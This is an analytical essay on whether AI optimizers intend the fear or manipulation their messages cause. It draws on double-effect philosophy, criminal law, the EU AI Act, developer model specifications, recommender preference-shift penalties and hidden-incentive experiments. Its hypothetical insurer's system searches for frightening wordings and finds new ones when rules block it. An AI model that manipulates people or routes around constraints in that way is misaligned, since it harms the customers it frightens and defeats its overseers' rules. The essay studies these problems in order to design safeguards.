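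A rule-writer has a slightly easier task than a philosopher who wants one criterion for every possible harm. An insurer's regulator only needs to list the responses to protect and the near-substitutes that count as the same response. The list might say, for example, that urgency, dread and panic all count as fear. This would block the redescriptions its author had thought of, but a system that searches many plans may find others.

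### Asking whether the plan uses people

In *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, Warren Quinn (1989) proposed giving up the question of closeness. He asks instead whether the agent intends to affect people in some way that will in fact harm them, whether or not the agent intends the harm. He calls the agency direct when an agent deliberately involves people in something, gains by way of their involvement, and harms them through it. The agency is indirect if the agent intends nothing of that kind for the victims, or if what the agent intends does not contribute to the harm.

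The explorers use dynamite on the man himself, and the terror bomber explodes bombs over the civilians to impress their leaders. Both are direct agents, even though something less than death would have been enough. Quinn thought direct agency worse because the agent presumes that the victims are available for the agent's purposes.

Under Quinn's test, the discounted bulletin is clearly a case of direct agency. The insurer gets customers to read it because their reading leads to sales, and reading it frightens them. This is true whether the sales come from fear, urgency or the discount, and it remains true under rule 3, where the system gains nothing from the fear. The test therefore covers a coincident byproduct that isn't intended on the first view and is permitted on the second. The river bulletins still don't count as direct agency, because that system gains nothing from anyone's reading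 them.

However, Quinn meant the test for cases in which the agent also violates somebody's moral rights. Fischer and colleagues explain that he needs this limit because, without it, a commander who orders troops into a justified battle would be a direct agent of harm to those who die. An accurate bulletin with a fair offer may violate no right. The insurer's case then depends on whether customers have a right not to be frightened for profit, and analyzing the insurer's intentions can't settle that. Even if the insurer did violate a right, the test would not ban its conduct, because Quinn held only that direct agency needs a larger benefit to justify it than indirect agency does.

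An appeal to "using people" can also condemn too much. Reibetanz (1998), in *A Problem for the Doctrine of Double Effect*, objects that one such rationale would make it wrong even to benefit people as a means. By that standard, a tutoring program that earned its fees by improving pupils' mathematics would be suspect.

Fischer and colleagues mainly object that the problem of closeness recurs under Quinn's test. In one of their examples, Jack wants Sam out of the library so that he can ask Mary on a date. He tells Sam a false story about music at a coffeehouse, knowing that drunk drivers are racing on the road there and will probably kill him. Sam goes and is killed. Jack has involved Sam in something that serves Jack's purpose and leads to Sam's death, so he is a direct agent by Quinn's test. Yet Sam's death plays the same role in Jack's plan as civilian deaths do in the tactical bomber's.

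Quinn could reply that the harm must come from exactly the aspect of the victim's involvement that serves the agent. That would clear Jack, because he needed Sam to be away from the library, and the road killed Sam. But it would also clear Bennett's terror bomber, who only needed the civilians to look dead. To condemn the bomber and clear Jack, Quinn has to say how close the useful aspect must be to the harmful one.

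The insurer would face this choice too. On the broad reading, it uses every customer its bulletin upsets. On the narrow reading, it can say that it gains from customers' attention to the discount, and that a different part of the page frightens them.

Fischer and colleagues also doubt that direct agency is always worse. In one pair of cases, someone saves valuable books from a bomb either by sending the unsuspecting Mary to carry it away or by leaving it on the table where she is working. Mary dies in both cases, and they seem equally hard to justify, even though the person uses her only in the first. Similarly, the insurer's bulletin may frighten tenants who aren't eligible to buy cover. The insurer gains nothing from frightening them, so by Quinn's test their fear counts for less than the customers' fear, though it may be just as bad for the tenants.

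Nelkin and Rickless nonetheless think that something like Quinn's approach is the doctrine's best hope. In *Three Cheers for Double Effect* (2014), before rejecting the closeness criteria, they defended a revised version of the doctrine against its many critics. They had given up the idea that intending harm is special, but still thought that intentions matter.

### The party and the doctrine of triple effect

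Anscombe called it nonsense to deny that people intend the means they choose. Kamm argues that a person can rely on an effect, and even act because it will happen, without intending it. Her example is the party host mentioned earlier. Liao (2008) sets out and criticises her reasoning in *The Loop Case and Kamm's Doctrine of Triple Effect*.

In Kamm's example, a host wants to throw a party to have fun, but won't do it if it means cleaning up alone. The guests will help because they will feel indebted, which is unpleasant for them. Kamm says the host acts *because* the guests will feel indebted but not *in order to* make them feel that way. Having fun is the host's primary reason for the party, and the guests' indebtedness is a secondary reason that only removes an objection to it. Kamm calls this the doctrine of triple effect because it distinguishes acting because of an effect from both intending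 it and merely foreseeing it.

She uses it to explain why it might be permissible to divert Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's trolley towards the one man on the loop, which leads back to the five. The person at the switch acts because the trolley will hit the man, but need not act in order to hit him. Liao doubts the comparison, because the host's fun and the mess are separate matters, while nobody at the switch would care whether the trolley hit the five from the front or from behind.

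Suppose the fun of the party is worth 10 to the host and the mess is worth −12, but the guests will feel indebted and clear up all of it. The party is then worth 10 with their help and −2 without it, so the host would cancel if their indebtedness brought no benefit. Their indebtedness is therefore a sought byproduct by the test used on the insurer's plans.

Under Ward and colleagues' definition, the host nevertheless doesn't intend the indebtedness, as Kamm also holds. If the alternative is staying in, guaranteeing the fun makes that worth 10, as much as the party. The fun is therefore enough by itself, and no minimal set includes indebtedness, because a host with no mess has no use for it.

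An insurer could build a message on this pattern. Suppose a detailed guide to flood cover persuades 12 customers in every hundred that they want it. The guide also teaches them to compare prices, and 8 of the 12 would buy from a rival if they did. But the guide frightens them too, and frightened customers don't compare prices. If fear has no other effect on sales, the insurer sells 12 policies per hundred customers and would sell only 4 if the guide didn't frighten them.

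| | Sales |
|---|---|
| Guide, as customers receive it | 12 |
| Guide, with fear at its usual level | 4 |
| Plain offer | 10 |
| Plain offer, with the guide's fear guaranteed | 10 |
| Plain offer, with the guide's interest in cover guaranteed | 12 |

Guaranteeing fear would not make the plain offer more effective, because nobody who receives it compares prices, but guaranteeing the customers' interest would make it as effective as the guide. Under the definition, the system therefore intends the interest but not the fear when the plain offer is the only alternative. Yet the guide would do worse than the plain offer if customers stayed calm.

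The insurer's cruder rules do better here. The guide has only 4 calm sales, so it fails rules 1 and 2 and loses under rule 3. An analyst can also repair the definition by adding a calmer version of the same guide to the alternatives. That version would sell 4 policies, or 12 if the fear were guaranteed, so the fear would count as intended. This works only if such a version exists and the analyst thinks of it.

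A programmer could also build Kamm's permission into software. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord list one condition against intending a bad effect and another against using it as a means. They explain that triple effect allows harm as a means if the agent does not explicitly intend it. Dropping the condition on means would let a system choose plans because the harm they cause is useful.

Liao doubts that even the host acts permissibly, because the host takes advantage of the guests' sense of obligation and could more respectfully have asked them to help. In a companion example, someone invites a very rich friend to an expensive restaurant, and would not have done so without expecting the friend to insist on paying. The purpose of the invitation is a pleasant evening, but the friend still serves as a source of money.

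Kamm answers that the guests only remove a problem they created and don't leave the host better off than if they had never come. Liao thinks friends owe each other more than leaving each other no worse off. Even if Kamm is right about friends, this answer doesn't cover the insurer's alarming bulletin, because the fear brings the insurer 14 sales it would not otherwise have made.

### A host who searches

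Kamm's host already wanted a party and noticed that the guests would help. An optimizer is more like a host who compares ten thousand possible parties, varying the guest list, the menu and the wording of the invitation, and picks the one with the highest score. If the score includes help with cleaning, the chosen party may well leave the guests feeling deeply indebted. Neither Kamm nor Liao discusses such a host, so extending the permission to an optimizer would require an argument that neither gives. Kamm's account of intention, which she takes from the philosopher Michael Bratman, suggests that the argument would fail.

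On that account, people who intend an effect look for ways to bring it about, whereas the person at the trolley switch doesn't look for ways to hit the man. A system that writes its own messages under rule 1 tries many wordings and keeps those that sell, including those that sell because they frighten. People who intend an effect also try another way if the first one fails, as the system did when rule 1 blocked the scare letters.

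Kamm adds that someone who gives the trolley an extra push, needed only to make it hit the man, clearly intends to hit him. Rule 1 gives the system a constant reason to do the equivalent, because once a bulletin has its 5 calm sales, any further sentence that frightens customers without putting off calm ones will raise total sales.

Finally, people who intend an effect reject plans that would prevent it. Kamm thinks the person at the switch could consistently try to pull the man off the track. But the system would cut a reassuring paragraph whenever that paragraph lost more sales made through fear than it gained through calm.

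People rarely care about a means for its own sake. A burglar who breaks a window intends to break it, even though he would have been just as happy with an open door. The same reasoning answers the possible objection that the system selects for sales and would equally have selected a wording that sold through humour.

Liao's criticism of Bratman's signs doesn't excuse the system either. He imagines a party guest whose mortal enemy asks for a tray of nuts. The enemy doesn't know that some of them are a kind he is fatally allergic to. The guest passes the tray and intends the death, though he hasn't looked for a way to kill his enemy and wouldn't be willing to try again. The example shows that people can intend an effect without displaying these signs, which is no reason to excuse a system that displays all of them.

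Kamm's permission applies more plausibly to a system that only ranks four plans written by staff, because the system does no searching of its own. The question then is why the staff wrote those plans. A system under rule 3 doesn't need the permission, because fear plays no part in its choice. For other systems, the case for the permission weakens as they compare more plans and gain more freedom to revise them.

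### Whether intention settles what is permissible

Some philosophers think all these repairs answer the wrong question. Judith Jarvis Thomson imagined a pilot who asks whether he may drop bombs that will destroy a munitions factory and also kill children. She thought it would be absurd to reply that it depends on what he would intend. The bombs, the factory and the children are the same whatever he intends, and he can't find the answer by examining his intentions.

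T. M. Scanlon developed the objection by separating whether an act is permissible from what it reveals about the person who does it. On his view, terror bombing is wrong because the rules of war allow destructive force only for certain military gains, such as destroying munitions. Frightening civilians by killing them is not among those gains. An agent's aims help others predict what the agent will do next, but they don't usually make an act wrong.

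The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a further reason for doubt in Joshua Knobe's experiments, which found that people are more likely to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it. For example, they may say that a driver who diverts a trolley onto a workman to save a rare flower intends the workman's death, but that a driver who does so to save five people only foresees it. If inspectors decide this way, their use of the label "side effect" depends on a moral judgement they have already made, so the label can't be the reason for that judgement.

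Defenders of double effect have several replies. The thesis *A Defence of the Doctrine of Double Effect* accepts that judging an agent's moral worth is different from judging whether an act is permissible, and builds its defence on that distinction. Ralph Wedgwood defends the modest claim about permissibility that there is normally a stronger reason against an act if a bad effect is intended than if the same effect is unintended. He explains this by saying that people are more fully involved, as agents, in what they aim at. On this view, Thomson's pilot can choose a plan without examining his feelings, because there is an extra reason against a plan that depends on children's deaths.

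Scanlon's concession about prediction matters more for an AI system than for a single pilot, because an operator approves a system that will write thousands of messages. Two systems might send the same bulletin this week, but the one that gains from fear will look for a more frightening wording next week. Even if Thomson is right that the reason behind one bulletin doesn't affect whether it is permissible, an operator has good grounds to prefer the system that gains nothing from fear. Those grounds are weaker if that system's best plan will keep causing just as much fear as a byproduct.

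*Objective Double Effect and the Avoidance of Narcissism* offers a version of the doctrine that doesn't require anyone to examine their own intentions. It holds that a benefit does less to justify an act when it comes at someone else's expense. The second view's proposal is similar, but it excludes such benefits completely instead of giving them less weight. If the insurer counted each fear sale as half a sale, the scare letters and the alarming bulletin would each score 12, the discounted bulletin 14.1 and the plain offer 10. The discounted bulletin would win, as it does under rule 3.

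If the discount works slightly less well and the bulletin makes only 9.9 calm sales, Rule 3 chooses the plain offer. But with fear sales at half weight, the bulletin still wins, by 13.9 to 10, and its fear is a sought byproduct. With a reduced weight, the plain offer wins only if the insurer counts each fear sale as less than one-eightieth of a sale.

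## Fourth view: foreseen or actual effects must count

People who hold the fourth view would judge the insurer's system by what its messages do to customers. Under this view, a bulletin that frightens people breaks a rule against frightening people, whether the fear is a means, a sought byproduct or a coincident one. If Thomson's pilot can't decide by examining his intentions whether to drop his bombs, an inspector may not need to know what the system intends either.

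Supporters of this view disagree about how strict the rule should be. The mildest proposal treats a result as intended if the system foresaw it as practically certain. Other supporters would count results that nobody foresaw, and some ask whether the operator did enough to avoid the harm.

### Foresight as a kind of intention

The philosopher Jeremy Bentham distinguished two kinds of intention in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789). A person intends a result directly if the prospect of it helped cause them to act. They intend it obliquely if they saw that it was likely but that prospect did not help cause them to act. Bentham's example is Sir Walter Tyrrel, who killed King William II on a hunt. If Tyrrel aimed at a stag but saw that he was just as likely to hit the king, he killed the king intentionally, though only obliquely.

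Bentham's distinction closely matches the one between sought and coincident byproducts. Under rule 1, the system chose the alarming bulletin partly because it expected fear to produce sales, so it intended the fear directly in Bentham's sense. Under rule 3, that expectation played no part in its choice of the discounted bulletin, so it intended the fear obliquely at most. A rule against both kinds of intention would stop both bulletins.

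English judges have struggled to decide how likely an obliquely intended result must be. In 1974 the House of Lords, then England's highest court, heard the case of Pearl Hyam, who had poured petrol through a rival's letterbox and set it alight. Two of the rival's daughters died. Hyam said she had only wanted to frighten the woman into leaving the neighbourhood. The judges upheld her conviction for murder because she had known that serious injury was highly probable.

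The same court later adopted a much stricter test. In *R v Woollin* (1998), a father had lost his temper and thrown his three-month-old son, who hit something hard and died. The trial judge told the jury they could convict him of murder if he had known there was a substantial risk of serious injury. The House of Lords reduced the conviction to manslaughter. It held that where a killer did not aim at death or serious injury, a jury may find intention only if that result was virtually certain and the killer knew it. Even then, the jury does not have to find intention.

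American criminal law often treats foreseen results separately instead of stretching the word "intention" to cover them. The Model Penal Code, a 1962 template for state laws, has four grades of fault. People act with purpose if they consciously aim at a result, and with knowledge if they are practically certain that it will follow. They are reckless if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and negligent if they should have noticed such a risk but did not. Under the code, knowledge suffices for a murder charge, just as purpose does.

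By these standards, the insurer could hardly deny knowing about the fear. Applying rule 3 requires estimating how many customers would buy if they were calm, and comparing that estimate with actual sales shows how many buy out of fear.

Whether the result is virtually certain depends on how many customers are counted. Each customer who receives the discounted bulletin has an 8% chance of buying out of fear. If the insurer sends it to 100 customers who decide independently, the chance that at least one buys out of fear is 1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰, or more than 99.9%. A rule about foresight therefore has to specify whether the system must foresee a particular customer's response or only that some customer will respond. Under the second version, almost any response becomes virtually certain once a system sends enough messages.

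A foresight test also covers the river bulletins, since the system that issues them may be practically certain that its forecast will alarm people. Courts handle the same problem by allowing a defence. In 2000 the English Court of Appeal considered an operation to separate conjoined twins that would save one girl and certainly kill the other. Two of the three judges accepted that the surgeons would intend the death in the sense used in *Woollin*, but the court allowed the operation, partly on the ground of necessity. A rule that borrowed the legal definition of oblique intention without the defences would ban accurate flood forecasts.

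### Legal standards that ask nothing about the system's mind

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, start from the worry that a company might escape liability by having software do what it would once have paid a person to do. This could happen if courts applied current laws as they stand, because many laws make liability depend on intention, and Ayres and Balkin think that current AI programs have no intentions in the human sense. For example, American courts can award up to $150,000 per work for "willful" copyright infringement, but a language model can't infringe willfully if it has no intentions.

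They propose that where a law requires an intention, courts should presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where a law requires purpose, knowledge or recklessness from a human, courts should ask instead whether the people who designed, maintained and deployed the program behaved reasonably. The people and companies behind the program would be liable, and the program itself would have no duties to anyone.

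The law already uses both devices. Ayres and Balkin cite a standard summary of American tort law, under which someone who knows that a result is "substantially certain" counts as having desired it. Contract law treats a party's intentions as what a reasonable person would take them to be.

"Foreseeable" is a much weaker condition than "virtually certain". It covers results that the insurer never considered but that a careful insurer would have. If the insurer's model wrongly attributes sales caused by fear to map searches, the system does not meet the causal definition of intention, because that definition depends on the system's own beliefs. Ayres and Balkin's presumption would still apply, because a reasonable insurer would know that such letters frighten people.

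Ayres and Balkin's main argument concerns why the law ever considers a person's actual state of mind. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors who charge someone with making online threats must show that the speaker had some understanding of the threatening character of the words. Otherwise, people unsure what the law allowed might keep quiet about things they were entitled to say. Ayres and Balkin argue that an AI program has no liberty to protect and does not censor itself for fear of prosecution, so this reason for a subjective test does not apply to it.

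One could object that the people who would have received the message also lose something. Ayres and Balkin answer that courts do not excuse a speaker who knowingly defames a public figure just because listeners might want to hear the statement. But that example involves a false statement. Although the program would not fear the courts, the insurer's lawyers would, so an insurer liable for every foreseeable fright might stop telling customers about real floods. Those customers would lose true information that could protect them.

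Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, criticise Ayres and Balkin for treating the absence of a mind as decisive. They argue that legal intent is a tool courts use to decide which promises bind, who deserves blame and who must guard against a risk, and that it has never been a report on what happens inside someone's head. In one well-known American case, a man signed an agreement to sell his farm and later said he had been joking. The court enforced the sale because his words and conduct had reasonably conveyed that he was serious. Courts also convict corporations, which have no minds, of crimes that require intent.

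On this view, a court can treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose without deciding whether the system is conscious. According to the law firm Jones Walker, Gervais and Nay separate the question of who is a legal person from how the law assigns intent and responsibility. They would reserve legal personhood for humans and entities the law designates, such as companies, and attribute the AI's conduct to the people or institutions responsible for it.

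In practice, Gervais and Nay differ less from Ayres and Balkin than the criticism suggests, since both pairs would let a court ascribe an intention to software and hold a human or a company liable. But Gervais and Nay give the system's behaviour more weight. They ran two experiments, one on whether AI agents keep pursuing a goal through a series of failures and another on whether they invent negotiating strategies that nobody programmed. If courts relied on this kind of persistence, they might treat the insurer's system differently under rule 1, where it finds another frightening plan when the first is blocked, than under rule 3, where it does not keep looking for ways to frighten people. Ayres and Balkin's presumption would apply equally under both rules, because the fear is foreseeable either way.

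### The European ban on manipulative techniques

In 2021 the European Commission published a draft AI Act that would have banned systems from using subliminal techniques "in order to" distort a person's behaviour in a harmful way. A provider could have argued that the distortion was only a byproduct. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes how the text changed during the negotiations. Article 5(1)(a) of the final Act, adopted in 2024, covers subliminal techniques with "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting behaviour. It also covers "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" with that objective or effect.

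The word "purposefully" could make intention matter again. An insurer might argue that its system found a frightening wording by trial and error, so nobody used the technique on purpose. In its February 2025 guidelines, the Commission interprets "purposefully manipulative" as a description of the technique. Future of Privacy Forum reports that the phrase covers techniques that exploit cognitive biases, psychological vulnerabilities or circumstances that make people easier to influence. The ban can apply even if neither the company supplying the system nor the one using it meant to cause harm.

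The guidelines make an exception when the result is incidental and the company took appropriate steps to prevent and reduce it. So the insurer would have to show that it took those steps, not just call the fear a side effect. The guidelines express the Commission's view, but the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on interpretation.

The test of effect also has limits. Recital 29, in the EU AI Act's explanatory preamble, states that no one need have intended significant harm. But it adds that it may be impossible to assume an intention to distort behaviour when the distortion comes from outside factors that the company could not reasonably foresee or control. It also protects lawful medical treatment and ordinary, lawful advertising.

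The ban applies only if a technique seriously impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The harm may be financial, physical or psychological, and small harms may add up over time. According to the guidelines, the ban does not cover a system that appeals to emotion but is transparent and gives accurate information. Customers who read the discounted bulletin learn about a real risk and get a real discount, so the insurer would probably be free to send it. Under Article 5, a lack of intent is no defense, but causing most of the fear in the insurance example would remain legal for other reasons.

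A neighbouring ban, Article 5(1)(b), might be a greater threat to the insurer. It forbids systems that exploit people's age, disability or social and economic situation with the objective or effect of distorting their behaviour, again where significant harm is likely. It does not require a subliminal or purposefully manipulative technique. The guidelines include the example of an algorithm that targets people in poor postcodes with predatory financial products. If the insurer's system learned that frightening bulletins produced the most sales in the poorest streets by the river and sent more of them there, the insurer could have trouble arguing that the targeting was an accidental result of using sales figures.

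### What AI developers' own rules turn on

Companies that develop large language models also write rules about how their models should influence people. OpenAI announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, in October 2026, that it had reorganised its rules around five values, including harm minimisation and human agency. An earlier version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), dates from October 2025. *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) serves a similar purpose for Anthropic's Claude models, and the company describes it as the final authority on its vision for Claude.

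Some clauses in these documents concern what the model or its user is aiming at. Others concern the method of influence or its results.

| Clause | What it turns on |
|---|---|
| OpenAI (2025): the model may not pursue revenue, self-preservation or other goals of its own | Aim |
| OpenAI (2025, kept in 2026): OpenAI will not allow the use of its models for manipulation or for undermining human autonomy | Aim of the use |
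| OpenAI (2026): the model should account for the foreseeable consequences of its actions | Foreseen effect |
| OpenAI (2026): the model should strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves | Effect |
| OpenAI (2026): the model should not get round a prohibition by delegating or acting indirectly | Method |
| Anthropic: the model should not exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass a person's rational agency | Method |
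| Anthropic: the model should not intentionally create false impressions through true statements or selective framing | Aim |

Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports the new wording on foreseeable consequences and human agency. The rule about delegation and indirect action comes from commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's comparison of the old and new rules. That rule would stop the AI in the Arbital example, which may not administer heroin, from building a machine or paying humans to do it.

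A rule about a model's aims can be hard to enforce without a second rule about its conduct, as one of OpenAI's examples illustrates. A user on the free plan who is short of money asks whether to upgrade. The 2025 rules forbid the model to pursue revenue for OpenAI, but it could recommend the paid plan as helpful advice and bring in revenue as a byproduct. OpenAI's commentary therefore adds that the model should avoid steering users towards paid options unless this clearly fits their goals and circumstances. An inspector can check this by reading the user's request and the model's advice.

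The 2025 version also told the model to minimise side effects and keep each action in proportion to its objective. OpenAI's examples were mostly practical, such as spending money, sending emails or deleting files. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, notes that the new version moves this principle from "root" level, which nobody outside OpenAI can override, to "user" level, which a user can. He regrets the change, though he reports an AI model's opinion that it makes no functional difference. A rule that users can waive makes sense when the side effects fall on the user's own files, but it protects an insurer's customers less well because they don't give the instructions.

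Anthropic's clauses would apply unevenly to the insurer's plans. The constitution allows appeals to emotion that are accurate and relevant, so Claude could presumably write a frightening bulletin about a real risk. If it then cut the paragraph explaining that most houses will stay dry, as the insurer's system did to make room for the discount, readers might get a false impression of their own danger. The cut would break the clause on selective framing only if Claude made it in order to mislead them. A rule about foreseeable consequences would cover the cut either way, although "accounting for" a consequence may mean weighing it and going ahead.

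### Care at a cost to oneself

A person can foresee a harm, have no wish to cause it and still do too little about it. Walzer's duty to accept extra risk, mentioned in the first section, addresses this case. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), he argues that without such a duty the doctrine of double effect makes it too easy to excuse civilian deaths as unintended. His example is the Free French pilots who bombed targets in occupied France during the Second World War. They flew low to bomb more accurately, which reduced the risk to civilians but increased their own.

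Under rule 3, the discounted bulletin beats the plain offer by only 0.1 calm sales per hundred customers and also produces 8 fear sales. The choice would change if the insurer were willing to bear even a slight cost for the customers' sake. For example, if it deducted just over one-eightieth of a sale from the score for each fear sale, the discounted bulletin would score below 10 and the system would send the plain offer.

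Walzer puts the limit roughly where any further risk would doom the mission or cause losses too heavy for it to be repeated, rather than assigning a value to each life. By that standard, an insurer would have to give up a great many sales before it could object that the duty was too expensive. But frightening a customer is a much smaller wrong than killing a civilian, so a rule-writer could reasonably ask for less. Applying the duty still means quantifying the harm, which a test of intention does not require.

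In *(Online) Manipulation: Sometimes Hidden, Always Careless* (2022), the philosopher Michael Klenk applies the idea of care to manipulation, arguing that manipulators need not intend to deceive or exploit anyone. On his account, someone manipulates a person if they aim to make that person do, think or feel something by a certain method and do not care whether the method reveals any reasons for it. Suppose a salesman tells a customer about a leaking roof because it sounds alarming. The roof may really leak, but he would have mentioned it as readily if it had no bearing on the purchase.

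Klenk's account distinguishes between the systems in the first section regardless of how many people they alarm. The news app's system aims to make people open the app and picks whatever wording achieves this, so it is careless in his sense. The river bulletin system doesn't aim to influence anyone, because its score depends only on the gauges.

The account is less favorable to rule 3. The system gains nothing from fear, but it still aims at sales. It picks the message that would sell best to calm customers, without checking whether the message gives them a reason to buy. A calm customer can buy because of a pointless countdown clock or a flattering photograph. The indifference the second view builds into the score therefore does not rule out manipulation in Klenk's sense. To rule it out, the insurer would have to reward the system for helping customers judge their own risk, for instance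 by asking them afterwards how likely their house is to flood and comparing their answers with a survey.

Klenk's account still requires an aim, since the manipulator must be trying to influence someone. An inspector would have to show that the insurer's system is trying to sell, which is easy, but not that it is trying to frighten. The account's drawback is that it would count a great deal of ordinary advertising as manipulation, including much that the EU rule protects.

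### Estimating and penalising changes in people

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose a training method that takes a recommender's effects on its users into account. They point out that whatever a recommender shows will influence its users, so choosing a recommender also means choosing what states of mind to induce. A recommender that optimises over a long period has a direct incentive to shift people's preferences towards whatever is easiest to satisfy. They want designers to estimate these shifts before releasing a system.

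The first step is to train a model of users on records of their past behaviour. The model must learn to predict both what users will click next and how their preferences change in response to what they see. It can then predict how those preferences would change under a recommender that nobody has used yet.

The designer then needs a standard for which changes are acceptable. Carroll and colleagues propose a set of "safe shifts", which form a region within which the designer trusts the system's influence. One candidate for the centre of the region is the way users' preferences would develop naturally, without the recommender. The designer can use the region to assess a finished system, or train a system to stay inside it. In simplified form, the training score is

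engagement − λ × distance from the safe shifts

where λ sets how heavily the designer penalises each unit of distance.

A path-specific objective also needs a default course for people's preferences, but uses it to make the system ignore its real influence. The 2022 method instead penalizes the system according to how far the predicted response departs from the default, so the system has a reason to limit that influence. In the ice cream example, an agent that lost more than 1 point for moving the person would take the long path instead of the ledge worth 2 points.

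Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users. Their model estimated preferences well and predicted how users would respond to new recommenders. Recommenders trained to stay in the trusted region could avoid manipulative behaviour and still generate engagement. This is encouraging evidence that a recommender can be useful even when its influence is limited, but it is weaker evidence about real services, because researchers know simulated users' true preferences and can check the model against them.

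A search for high-scoring plans may also find the mistakes in such a model. Suppose the model badly underestimates the fear caused by one wording in every thousand. An insurer's system that compares ten thousand wordings will find about ten of these, and they will look excellent, with high sales and little predicted fear. A rule about effects can therefore fail much as a rule about intention can. But here the insurer can send a message to a few customers and ask how frightened they are, which would expose the mistake.

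### A cap on fear sales

The insurer could apply the fourth view with a rule 4 that rejects any plan making more than 3 fear sales per hundred customers. The scare letters make 16, the alarming bulletin 14 and the discounted bulletin 8, so all three fail. The plain offer passes, and the system sends it. Rules 1, 2 and 3 all let a frightening bulletin through. A ban on all intended fear blocked such bulletins, but it would also reject the frank bulletin, which rule 4 allows because it makes only one fear sale.

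The cap alone does not remove the system's reason to frighten people. Suppose the staff add a milder bulletin that produces 9 calm sales and 3 fear sales. Its total of 12 beats the plain offer's 10, so the system chooses the bulletin, losing one calm sale to gain the three fear sales the cap allows. If the insurer also applied rule 3, the bulletin would score only 9 and the plain offer would win. The cap limits how many sales come from fear, and rule 3 stops the system from seeking those sales, so the two work better together than either alone.

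The cap also counts purchases rather than frightened people. A bulletin would pass if it terrified all hundred customers but persuaded only three to buy, or if it terrified tenants who aren't eligible for cover. An insurer that wanted to reduce fear would have to measure it directly, perhaps with a short survey.

The most serious objection is that rule 4 can block an honest warning when the river is about to flood. Suppose the warning, sent with an offer of cover, would make 10 calm sales and 9 fear sales. It fails rule 4, so the system sends the plain offer, which does not mention the flood. The system might instead soften the warning until it passed the rule, and some customers would then leave their cars by the river. A direct limit on fear would be no better, because it would also stop the river bulletins.

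The insurer counts from a default level of fear, and much depends on which default it chooses. So far, the default has been the fear customers would feel on receiving the plain offer. The insurer could instead use the fear they would feel after reading the river service's own bulletin. Suppose the bulletin would frighten people enough to account for 1 fear sale in an ordinary week and 8 in the week of the flood.

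| Message | Fear sales above the plain offer | Fear sales above the river service's bulletin |
|---|---|---|
| Bulletin with discount, ordinary week | 8 | 7 |
| Honest warning, week of the flood | 9 | 1 |

With the new default, a cap of 3 allows the warning but still blocks the discounted bulletin. The rule now limits fear beyond what the facts would cause, which is closer to what most people object to.

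The new default works because the river service measures the river and has no policies to sell. If the insurer estimated how frightened a well-informed customer would be, it would gain by setting the figure high. The natural course that Carroll and colleagues suggest for recommenders would be an unsafe substitute. If a false rumour spread that a dam upstream had cracked, people would be terrified even without the system, so a message that kept them terrified would add nothing to the usual level and would pass.

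If the baseline is instead the river service's bulletin, all the panic caused by the rumour counts as excess. Even the plain offer might then exceed the cap, because frightened people would rush to accept it. In that case, only messages that corrected the rumour would pass, so the limit on fear would in effect be a duty to inform. That seems right for a public warning service, but an insurer could fairly ask why it must answer for a rumour it did not start.

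Another reply to the objection is to exempt accurate messages, as the Commission's guidelines broadly do. This would allow the flood warning, but it would also allow the alarming bulletin, which is accurate too and which rule 4 was supposed to stop. A narrower exemption, drawn from Walzer's duty of care, would let an accurate message exceed the cap if no calmer wording would inform people equally well. To apply it, the insurer could test two versions of each message and ask readers what they had understood. If readers of both versions learned which streets would flood and when, the insurer would have to send the calmer one, even if that version sold less insurance.

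This reply requires someone to decide what people ought to have understood. For a flood forecast, river gauges soon let us check the answer, but we have no comparable way to settle what people ought to conclude about politics. A limit on how far a recommender may move people's politics also needs a usual level, and voters who disagree about politics are likely to disagree about where to set that level.

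## How often useful goals and manipulated responses coincide

In the insurance example, rule 3 cuts fear sales from 16 per hundred customers to 8. These figures are invented, and with different ones fear sales might have fallen to zero or hardly at all. Removing the incentive is enough if pursuing permitted goals rarely produces manipulated responses, but if it often does, someone has to limit the responses themselves.

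Several experiments are relevant, but most reward a system for the response a rule-writer would want to forbid. They therefore mainly measure how readily training finds manipulation that is rewarded, and provide much less evidence about how much manipulation would remain without that reward.

### Learners that count only the present

Krueger and colleagues call an incentive "hidden" if a learner behaves as though it were absent, and "revealed" if the learner would come to act on it with enough training. They built two small tasks, called unit tests, to check whether a training method keeps an incentive hidden. In one, a learner plays each round against its own previous move, choosing to cooperate or defect. Defecting earns half a point more than cooperating in the current round but lowers the next round's score by a full point. Always defecting averages −0.5 points a round, compared with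 0 for always cooperating. The researchers set the learners to count only the current round's score, so the learners should defect. A learner that cooperates is improving its later scores, which it was supposed to ignore.

With ordinary training, the learners almost always defected. The researchers then added population-based training, an outer process that replaces the worst learners with copies of the best. Each learner's objective still covered only the current round, but many now cooperated. Larger populations and more frequent selection made cooperation more common. The same pattern appeared in the other unit test, a prediction task in which a learner could make one number easier to predict in the next round by mispredicting another in the current one.

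Selection had this effect even when it used only one round's scores. A learner that is cooperating now probably cooperated in the previous round too, so its present score tends to be higher. Q-learning can make the same mistake without an outer process, because it credits an action with rewards that an earlier action produced. In three of five runs, a Q-learner that gave no weight to future rewards still cooperated 80–90% of the time.

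Cooperation here is a sought byproduct, because its benefits help decide which learners or actions survive.

The proposed remedy, context swapping, rotates the learners through separate copies of the task. If a learner gives something up to improve its surroundings, the next learner to arrive gets the benefit and ranks above it. In the unit tests, this reduced cooperation almost to its level under ordinary training, although cooperation still reached 20% in some cases with ten learners and selection after every round.

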